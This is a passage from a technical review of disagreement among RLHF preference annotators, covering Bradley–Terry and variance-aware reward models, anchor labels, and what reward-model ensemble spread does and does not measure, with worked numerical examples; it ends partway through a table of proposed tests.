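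The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of divergence from reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, which is decent agreement, but identifying the causes is still partly a matter of judgement. The table gives the frequency of each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

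| Cause | Example of a prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
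| Capabilities | A sum written in garbled text | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Find a generator of a multiplicative group | 14% | 24% |

The study concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences, but it has no repeat labels, so it is unclear how many of the dissenters would have dissented again.

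Even a fairly low rate of noise can make annotators disagree on many pairs. Suppose all four annotators have the same preference on every pair, but each picks the other response 12% of the time. Ignoring ties and the strength of preferences, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label. With the same 12% noise, the share would be 32% for three annotators and 47% for five. This makes it hard to compare MultiPref with HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair.

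Rare slips alone can't explain the results. Annotators who slipped 12% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.58, far above the reported 0.268, even allowing for the weighting in that figure. The additional disagreement could come from stable differences in taste, or from many pairs being so close that everyone's choice is nearly random. The pairs with significant preferences in both directions are the best evidence against near-random choice, although some PRISM participants gave very different scores to the same answer.

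The list of causes also lacks a comparison group. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes only in disputed pairs, but two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format. Testing how much these differences matter would require someone to classify both disputed and agreed pairs without knowing which were which. If 38% of the agreed pairs also had an obvious difference in length, length would be a poor explanation for the disputes.

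Reward models are bad at predicting when annotators will disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The predicted gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs overall and rose to 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides.

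They also checked whether a small margin predicts strong disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every label instead of the majority vote didn't help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. The models were tested on new pairs and had to predict from the text alone which ones would divide people, though in principle training on every label should move the prediction for a pair towards the true split. A language model judge did no better on MultiPref, declaring a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs where they diverged.

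### Different tastes, different readings or different knowledge

Repeat labels would show how much of the disagreement is stable, but they wouldn't explain it. Maria may consistently choose the short answer to the necklace question because she likes brevity, because she thinks the form asks for the answer that is quickest to read, or because she missed a mistake in it.

Annotators can read the same instruction differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. A retest can't detect it, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. This may be why the occupation coders agreed more with colleagues from their own institute.

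How a developer should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalisation may be appropriate if people value different things, but that the developer should clarify the question if people have understood it differently. If some annotators don't know enough to judge, the developer needs better-informed annotators or a way for the current ones to check facts.

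Zhang and colleagues' list includes possible examples of each of these explanations. Length, format and aesthetic taste seem to be matters of preference. "Pretend you are a postgresql server" can sensibly be read in two ways, and one response describes the server while the other starts acting as one. The mathematical prompt asks for a way to find a generator of a group, but one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know number theory could easily prefer that response. The Schrödinger's cat example is harder to classify, since what annotators already know may lead them to prefer the simpler explanation.

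*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a panel of AI annotators about 64%. Lack of expertise probably explains some of the human annotators' 30% disagreement with the experts. To estimate how much, we'd need to know how often experts agree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

Background information about annotators can show that a difference between them is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews evidence that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic, and contrasts these lasting influences with temporary states that affect people while they work. But a link between beliefs and labels doesn't show whether annotators define "toxic" differently or disagree about how bad the text is. *The Structure of Disagreement in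 Emotion Annotation* also found differences that recurred across items, a pattern that can't be detected without annotator identifiers.

Changing the task gives more direct evidence. The table lists some changes a developer could make and the results to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Change to the task | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes or values | Ask "Which would you rather receive?" instead of "Which is more helpful?" | People still disagree |
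| Different readings of the instruction | Define "helpful", or ask separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive | People agree much more |
| Different knowledge | Point out factual errors, or provide a reference answer | The less informed annotators change their labels |

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend differential item functioning analysis, which test designers use to find unfair exam questions. It compares people from different groups who give similar ratings overall, to find items they still rate differently. The analysis needs several items meant to measure the same quality.

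None of these tests fully separates differences in interpretation from differences in values. If the new instruction is "prefer the shorter answer", annotators will all agree, but only because they are no longer reporting their own preferences. An annotator may also read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support. Their interpretation is then hard to separate from their values, and asking what they would want for themselves is probably more informative than giving them another definition of "helpful".

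### What a reward model learns from pooled labels

A standard reward model doesn't account for stable differences between annotators, whatever their cause. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's identity, their reading of the instructions and their mood. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it far more than it benefits the others.

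A Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled labels provably ranks responses by their average win rate against all alternatives. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of responses equally common, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

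The reason is fairly simple. If we raise a response's score slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between its predicted wins and its actual wins. At the lowest loss that difference has to be zero, so for each response:

sum of predicted win rates against the others = sum of actual win rates against the others

A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the best average record must get the highest score. (The small penalty that keeps scores from growing doesn't change the order.)

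We can adapt an example from their proof by adding a third necklace answer, the single word "Gold". Suppose 100 people have these stable opinions of the three answers:

| Number of people | Short answer | Long answer | "Gold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The short answer beats each of the others 60–40. The long answer loses to it but beats "Gold" 90–10, because hardly anyone dislikes the long answer that much. The average win rates are therefore 60% for the short answer, 65% for the long one and 25% for "Gold". The reward model puts the long answer first:

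| Pair | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short over long | 60% | 46.4% |
| Short over "Gold" | 60% | 73.6% |
| Long over "Gold" | 90% | 76.4% |

The predictions for each answer add up to the right total, but the model predicts the wrong winner in the main contest. The short answer also has a higher average rating, 6.0 compared with 2.8, and more labels wouldn't fix the problem.

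The result also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 annotators who favor the short answer pretended to prefer "Gold" to the long answer, the long answer's average win rate would drop to 35% and the short answer would come first.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. If people compare only two responses to a prompt, the one with the higher win rate is the majority's choice, and a flexible model could fit the split exactly. The problem arises when scores have to be consistent across several responses, or across similar responses to different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, in which case the model ranks responses by their average utility. Variation from moods and slips may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement over an answer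 that 60 people love and 40 can't stand clearly doesn't.

### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response. In the simplest version, this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, both of which the model predicts from the text. The chance of choosing A over B is then:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

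Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula is Thurstone's law with unrelated impressions, except that a neural network supplies the means and standard deviations. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large standard deviation s.

The variance doesn't represent model ignorance. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it is meant to capture hidden context and would remain with unlimited data. (Some later reward models claim to report both kinds of uncertainty.)

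They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. In the original data a model could often guess the criterion from the prompt. To hide it, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explained:

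r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average s²)

It was 0.89 for models trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The variance reflected the conflict between the criteria, but researchers had created that conflict in half of the data, which makes it easier to find than a conflict among ordinary annotators.

They also used 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful one obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful response a higher mean in 30.5% of pairs. When they instead ranked responses by the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalises divisive responses, the figure fell to 20.3%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons also fell, from 68.4% to 66.4%.

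Zhang and colleagues found this version disappointing on real disagreements. On MultiPref, it picked the annotators' preferred response only 53.3% of the time and scored 0.549 at detecting diverging pairs. Their own version also uses the strength of each preference, treating a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It also allows the two scores to be correlated during training. Its accuracy was 66.4%, about the same as a Bradley–Terry model's. Its detection score of 0.615 was better than chance, but it would still miss many disputes.

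### Why the variance is hard to pin down

Different means and variances can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose the short necklace answer has a mean 0.358 higher than the long one's, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a 60% chance of choosing the short answer. It also gives 60% if the difference is 3.58 and both standard deviations are 10. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether people see a small difference between the answers and broadly agree about each one, or see a large difference but disagree widely about each one.

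With only one pair, we can't tell which response is divisive, because standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2 give the same 60% as two standard deviations of 1. Comparisons with other responses can narrow this down, but the predicted percentages stay the same if we add the same number to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state this as their starting point in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

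If the multiplier were the same for every prompt, it wouldn't matter much, because r² and the ranking of responses by variance would stay the same. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier without affecting any choice probability. Comparisons alone therefore can't show that opinions of the necklace answers vary more than opinions of the hot pot answers. A neural network will still estimate both variances, but the estimates depend partly on how it happens to generalise.

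Labels such as "slightly better" add some information. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale, provided everyone means the same thing by "slightly". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether such labels in HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, predict the choices of annotators left out of the calculation. The test supports using preference strength as a signal, but it can't distinguish a larger gap in reward from a gap that is larger only relative to the noise, and it doesn't establish that the steps on the scale are equally far apart.

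### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels about individual responses. Is this response good enough to pass a low threshold, t₁? Does it also pass a higher one, t₂? They call these labels anchors. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing, and z₁ and z₂ are the same probabilities converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, then:

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

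μ = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and 84% of people think the long necklace answer passes the first and 16% think it passes the second. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the answer has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If 97.7% of people think the short answer passes the first threshold and 2.3% think it passes the second, its mean is also 6 but its standard deviation is only 1. A direct comparison of the two answers would split 50–50 and would not show this difference in standard deviation.

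Two thresholds are enough because each response has two unknowns. But the method assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. If half the pool rates an answer 2 and the other half rates it 10, 50% will pass both thresholds, and the formula fails because z₁ and z₂ are equal.

In a simulation where opinions followed bell curves and the same opinions produced both the anchors and the choices, the method recovered the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench and PPE-P, two collections of response pairs where the preferred response is known. The table shows the accuracy of their largest, eight-billion-parameter models trained on the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied.

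| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer2: RewardBench | HelpSteer2: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

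The improvements are large on RewardBench after training on MultiPref and small elsewhere. There are exceptions among the smaller models too. With three billion parameters and MultiPref data, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 58.2% on PPE-P, lower than the plain Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

It isn't clear that better variance estimates caused the improvements. The anchors came from models rather than people. Skywork is an existing reward model, and the DeepSeek models scored each response on six qualities, such as clarity and factual correctness. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table, so its anchors may have helped by transferring information about good responses from Skywork. Such transfer can't fully explain the improvements, because a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors reached 83.8%,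 above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own 81.7%. A fairer test would train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same extra labels, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

The meaning of the variance depends even more on where the anchors come from. The formulas need the share of people who think a response passes each threshold. But in the experiments on real preference data, each response got a single score from one model, and Fang and colleagues turned it into two labels by setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. One score contains no information about how much people differ. The reward model may still learn a large standard deviation where the score is hard to predict from the text, but that doesn't measure disagreement among annotators.

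Fang and colleagues show that anchors weaken the correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation. Without anchors, responses with high means tended to have predictable standard deviations, so the standard deviation added little information. To test whether the variance produced with anchors tracks human disagreement, researchers would need to collect anchors from many people for each response, and collect some of them twice from the same person to see how much of the variance comes from people changing their minds.

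## What the spread of an ensemble contains

The spread of a reward model ensemble is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty, but it also depends on how people's preferences are divided and on several choices the developer makes when building the ensemble.

### Resampling the labels for one pair

Suppose 200 annotators label the necklace pair once each, and 120 choose the short answer. To train each member of the ensemble, the developer draws 200 labels at random from this set, putting each one back before drawing the next. The number of votes for the short answer varies between members, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 7. One member might be trained on 113 votes for the short answer and another on 127.

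A model flexible enough to fit this pair exactly predicts whatever share it sees, so these two members predict 56.5% and 63.5%. For a pair with n labels and a share p, the general formula is:

spread in probability ≈ √( p(1 − p) / n )

This is also the typical error of a share estimated from n labels. Resampling imitates what would happen if the developer recruited another 200 people.

The reward margins vary too. A prediction of 56.5% corresponds to a margin of 0.26 and a prediction of 63.5% to a margin of 0.55. Near a share p, a small change in the margin changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Dividing the first formula by p(1 − p) therefore gives:

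spread in reward margin ≈ √( 1 / (n p(1 − p)) )

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a variant in which each member gives every label a weight of either 2 or 0, with equal probability. Each member ignores about half the labels, but the two formulas still hold.

### The same pair on different scales

The table compares the necklace pair with a pair on which people split 95–5. The last column gives the mutual information, the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty.

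| Split | Labels | Spread in probability | Spread in margin | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.0036 |
| 95–5 | 200 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.0036 |
| 60–40 | 20,000 | 0.0035 | 0.014 | 0.000036 |
| 95–5 | 20,000 | 0.0015 | 0.032 | 0.000036 |

With 200 labels each, the divided pair looks more uncertain than the 95–5 pair in probability but less uncertain in margin. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so even a large difference between two high margins makes little difference to the predicted probabilities. Only about ten labels on the 95–5 pair go against the majority, so a few more or fewer would change the margin a lot.

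Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call the effect on probabilities boundary suppression. If the members' average prediction is μ, the variance of their predictions can't exceed μ(1 − μ), however much their margins differ. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) warns that a drop in aleatoric uncertainty can therefore look like a drop in epistemic uncertainty. It recommends using the variance of the logits instead, which for a pair of responses are the reward margins. Using logits avoids the suppression, but the table shows that margins also depend on how people split, in the opposite direction.

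Toure and Stephens instead divide the variance for each possible outcome by twice its average probability and add up the results. With two outcomes, this gives:

mutual information ≈ Var(p) / (2μ(1 − μ))

Substituting the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n gives 1/(2n) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a pair with its own labels, this measure therefore depends only on the number of labels, not on how they split. Toure and Stephens caution that the approximation is less accurate when the members' predictions are skewed, which is more likely near 0 or 1.

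The best scale depends on the decision. If the developer only wants to know which answer most people prefer, the result is more certain for the 95–5 pair, despite its larger spread in margin. Its margin of 2.94 is about nine standard deviations from zero, while the necklace margin of 0.405 is less than three. If the developer uses the margin itself to train an assistant, error in the margin affects the training directly. Gleave and Irving chose pairs for labelling by their variance in probability. Among pairs with the same number of labels, this favours those that divide people.

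With 20,000 labels, the spreads in probability and margin fall to a tenth of their earlier values, but people are just as divided, so a small spread is not evidence that people agree.

### Noise and stable disagreement

These figures don't depend on whether annotators waver or have settled tastes, as long as every label comes from a new, unidentified person. Saravanan and colleagues proved that only the overall split affects such labels, so ensembles trained on the wavering pool and the settled pool will have the same spread on average.

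The formulas contain p(1 − p), which is the sum of within-annotator noise and between-annotator disagreement, and the spread depends only on that total.

This changes when the same people supply many labels. Suppose a developer recruits ten annotators from a large pool and collects 20 labels from each, all on the necklace pair or on pairs so similar that the same tastes decide them. In the settled pool, each person gives the same answer 20 times, so the developer has 200 labels but only ten opinions. With m annotators and k labels from each, the variance of the estimated share is:

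Var(p_a) / m + E[p_a(1 − p_a)] / (mk)

Extra labels from the same people reduce only the second term. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share, which is the square root of this variance.

| Labels | Wavering pool | Mixed pool | Settled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 annotators, 1 label each | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10 annotators, 20 labels each | 0.035 | 0.083 | 0.155 |
| 10 annotators, 2,000 labels each | 0.0035 | 0.078 | 0.155 |

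An ensemble that resamples individual labels does not capture this difference. If the labels split 60–40, its spread is about 0.035 with 200 labels and 0.0035 with 20,000, whichever pool they came from. In the bottom right-hand case, the spread is about 45 times too small.

The remedy is to resample people. For each ensemble member, the developer draws ten annotators with replacement and uses all their labels. With 20 labels per annotator, the spread is then about 0.15 in the settled pool and about 0.035 in the wavering pool. Comparing this ensemble with one that resamples labels can therefore reveal stable disagreement, but only if the developer has recorded who gave each label.

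Some datasets do rely on a small group of prolific annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators made 86,529 judgements about whether social media posts contain hate speech. The average annotator judged about 4,800 posts, with a standard deviation of nearly 3,200. If a large population had settled opinions that split 60–40 on some type of post, an estimate of that split from 18 random people would typically be off by about 12 percentage points, however many posts they judged. That error doesn't matter if the developer cares only about those 18 people.

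### Inputs that no label constrains

Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair, so a reward model has to rely on labels for similar pairs. One of the methods in *RewardUQ* makes this explicit. It computes each reward as a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model, and estimates how uncertain the weights are. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty about their margin is:

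√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), where H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training labels, and λ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. If all n labels are for the same pair and λ is tiny, the expression becomes the earlier formula for the spread in margin.

In its experiments, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves out the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to save computation. The uncertainty about the margin then no longer depends on how much people disagree. For a pair with 200 labels of its own, it is about 0.07 whether people split 60–40 or 95–5.

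Now suppose two answers differ only in whether they include a poem, and no training pair differs in that way. The labels contain no information about the weight on this feature. If the feature difference is 1, the uncertainty about the margin is 1/√λ:

- With λ = 100 it is 0.1, so most plausible predictions lie between 47% and 53%.
- With λ = 1 it is 1, so most lie between 27% and 73%.
- With λ = 0.01 it is 10, so most are close to 0% or 100%.

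The developer knows equally little about the annotators' taste for poems in all three cases. Only the setting of λ differs.

Ensembles have a similar problem. In a linear model without a penalty, training never changes the weight on the poem feature, so each member keeps its random starting value, and the spread depends on how widely the developer scattered those values. *RewardUQ* preserves this variety with a penalty that keeps each member close to its own starting point. If the penalty instead pulls weights towards zero, then after enough training every member gives the poem feature a weight of zero and predicts 50%. The variance split is then 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic, which counts complete ignorance as chance.

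The spread also depends on the features. If the language model gives two different answers nearly the same features, no set of weights can separate them, and all the members will score them alike. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar because they had all started from one pretrained model. They saw a trade-off, since staying close to that model reduces both the number of labels needed and the variety among members.

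### Why raw rewards exaggerate the spread

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the arbitrary constant in each member's scores can be different for every prompt. One prompt may therefore have a much larger reward spread than another for reasons unrelated to the labels.

The offsets can even change which answer an ensemble prefers. Some developers take the lowest score that any member gives, to be cautious. Suppose three members score the necklace answers like this:

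| Member | Short answer | Long answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The lowest scores are −3 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the ensemble ranks the long answer higher. Adding 20 to both of B's scores doesn't change B's prediction, but the lowest scores become 5 for the short answer and 4 for the long one, so the ensemble now ranks the short answer higher. The same problem can occur with the median but not with the mean, because the added constant raises both answers' means by the same amount.

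*RewardUQ* limits such offsets with a penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues on the square of the two rewards' sum, which pulls each member's scores for a pair towards opposite sides of zero. Without it, the offsets would also distort the bounds on a preference that *RewardUQ* derives from reward uncertainty. The upper bound uses the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest for the other, as if the two errors were unrelated. If one member scores the responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, the bounds run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, although both members predict a 73% probability that the first response is preferred.

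Comparing margins avoids the problem because the offset cancels:

Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

In this example, both variances and the covariance are 50, so the variance of the margin is zero. When a prompt has more than two responses, a developer can subtract each member's average score for that prompt before comparing members.

### Varying only the seed

Many teams train every member of an ensemble on the same labels and change only the random seed. Suppose six of the ten labels for the necklace pair favour the short answer. Every member that fits these labels exactly will predict 60%, so the spread is zero. But a share estimated from ten labels is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

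In a position paper titled *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman describe this as a missing part of the variance. A trained model's prediction depends on the dataset it happened to get and on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. The total variance splits accordingly:

total variance = average variance between seeds on one dataset + variance between datasets of the average prediction

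They call the two parts procedural and data uncertainty. An ensemble that varies only the seed estimates the first and leaves out the second.

Researchers measured the gap between the variance that ordinary ensembles report and the variance across 200 networks, ten trained on each of 20 separate datasets. They used an artificial problem in which a network predicts a number from a single input, so they could generate as much data as they liked.

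| Method | Variance, 100 training points | Variance, 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 datasets, 10 seeds each | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble with different seeds | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble with resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With 100 points, both ensembles captured less than a fifth of the variance. Their estimates varied too much between runs to tell from the table which was better, but the gap between them and the first row is much larger than that variation.

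Resampling the data didn't help because, as Jiménez and colleagues explain, it can only reuse the data a developer already has. In MultiPref, for example, four people label each pair. If all four choose the same response, every resample is unanimous and the predicted share never varies. Yet four people drawn from an evenly divided pool would all choose the same response one time in eight.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also studies this kind of uncertainty mathematically, but assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the right probabilities. That assumption fails for a Bradley–Terry model when people's preferences form a cycle.

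For a large dataset, Jiménez and colleagues suggest splitting the data into separate parts as a practical substitute for fresh data. They divided one real dataset into 100 parts of about 12,000 observations each and trained five networks on each part. Because each network was trained on only about 12,000 observations, the result would overstate the data uncertainty of a model trained on the full dataset.

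### One model per annotator

Davani and colleagues built ensembles in which each member predicts the labels of one annotator. In one version, they trained a separate language model for each of the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus. In another, the annotators shared a language model but each had their own final layer (head). They measured uncertainty as the variance of the 18 predicted labels. This variance correlated more strongly with disagreement in the real labels than two standard measures did, one based on a single model's predicted probability and the other on random changes to the network (Monte Carlo dropout).

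Davani and colleagues call this model uncertainty, but it is mostly a prediction of between-annotator disagreement. If each member learns one person's probability from k labels, the variance between members is roughly:

Var(p_a) + E[p_a(1 − p_a)] / k

With 20 labels per person, the spread is 0.012 for the wavering pool, 0.069 for the mixed pool and 0.24 for the settled pool. The 0.012 is all estimation error, since the people in the wavering pool don't differ. As the number of labels per person grows, the three figures approach 0, 0.06 and 0.24, so more labels don't remove the spread if people really disagree.

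The estimation error can be serious for people who supply few labels. Davani and colleagues also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that 82 people labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine of them gave fewer than 1,000 labels, and six gave fewer than 100. For some emotions, certain annotators had no positive examples for their heads to learn from. Sharing most of the network helps. On the Gab data, the version with separate heads scored 59.5 out of 100 at predicting the majority label, compared with 53.5 for 18 separate models and 57.3 for an ordinary model.

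Their measure also turns each prediction into a yes or no before calculating the variance. In the mixed pool, 60 members would predict the short answer and 40 the long one. The variance of those labels is 0.24, four times the true variance of people's probabilities. In the wavering pool, all the members would predict the short answer, so the variance would be zero.

The comparison with real disagreement is also limited because each post had only about three labels and no annotator labeled the same post twice, so the disagreement being predicted includes within-annotator noise. A separate model trained to predict disagreement directly from the text reached a correlation of 0.47, about as good as the versions with a shared network. Annotator-specific parts may therefore be unnecessary if the aim is only to find divisive posts, though they are more useful for predicting who will disagree.

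Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, found that separate heads gave better uncertainty estimates than a single head when choosing which data to label, and saved up to 70% of the labelling budget. But averaging the heads' probabilities pools the predictions again. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) averaged them on another hate speech dataset, and the predictions were better calibrated but not more accurate. The paper notes that averaging can hide minority views even when individual heads have learned them.

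### Changing the pretrained model

Members can also start from different pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

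Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. An ensemble that combined the two families would have a large spread on such questions because the preference labels had not overridden what the language models learned earlier, not because annotators were divided over love and freedom. An ensemble built only on Gemma would not reveal this effect of earlier training.

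Changing even the random seed used in pretraining can increase the spread of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but they disagreed on other responses. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run.

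The table summarises what each choice contributes. Members usually have different seeds as well, so the other rows often include the effect in the first row.

| What differs between members | What the spread measures | What happens with more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The effect of random choices in training | Falls towards zero where the labels settle the prediction |
| Sample of labels | Sampling error, if each label comes from a different person | Falls towards zero |
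| Sample of annotators | Sampling error, including who happened to take part | Falls towards zero only if there are also more annotators |
| Annotator, with one model each | Stable disagreement, plus the error in each person's model | Approaches the stable disagreement |
| Pretrained model | Differences in what the models learned before seeing any preference labels | Shrinks where labels settle the prediction, and may persist elsewhere |

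### Errors that every member shares

None of these ensembles can detect a mistake that all the members make. Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble with five different pretraining seeds to train a chatbot to be helpful. About half of the chatbot's answers ended up as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. The members all gave lists high scores, so combining them didn't prevent the problem.

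Jiménez and colleagues show that a shared error can also end up in the estimate of noise. Their networks predict both an average and a variance for each input. Where the predicted average is wrong, the variance has to cover the mistake as well as the real noise:

expected estimate of the noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

If the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted average is off by 3, the estimated noise variance is 10 (1 + 3²). In one artificial problem, this happened where the true curve was hard to learn and there was almost no noise, so the ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty there.

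With preference labels, an error shared by every ensemble member can make annotators look more divided or more unanimous than they are. If every member predicts that 60% of people will choose the short answer in the necklace pair, but 90% do, the ensemble's total variance is 0.24, with none of it from disagreement between members, while the true variance of the label is only 0.09. If every member predicts 90% and the true share is 60%, the ensemble's variance is 0.09 and the true variance is 0.24.

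Jiménez and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to regularisation, the penalties and other techniques that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Suppose nine out of ten annotators choose the short answer, and a developer adds half the square of the margin to the total loss. The best margin falls from 2.2 to about 1.24, so the prediction falls from 90% to about 78%. If each member were trained on resampled labels, their predictions would have a spread of about 9.5 percentage points without the penalty and about 6 with it. The penalty makes the members agree more closely, but if the true share is 90%, it also gives them a shared error of about 12 points.

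They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared errors separately, for example with held-out data. But the estimates aren't always lower bounds. Reward offsets and very weak penalties can make the spread far too large, and the Laplace approximation, another method they tested, gave a variance of 4.2 in the case where the reference was 0.041. Held-out labels are a more direct check. A few hundred new labels on necklace questions would show that the members all predict 60% where 90% of people choose the short answer, but labels on programming questions probably wouldn't.

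## Testing whether ensemble spread tracks ignorance

Held-out labels can show that an ensemble is wrong about necklaces, but not whether its spread indicated that it might be. To test that, a developer needs experiments in which the label noise or the unfamiliarity of the inputs is already known. The table lists four, in a sensible order for running them.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare spread with error on pairs whose true split is known | Errors are larger where the spread is larger, and by about the right amount | Large errors are as common where the spread is small |
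| Flip some training labels at random | The noise estimate rises and the ignorance estimate stays put | The ignorance estimate rises with the noise |
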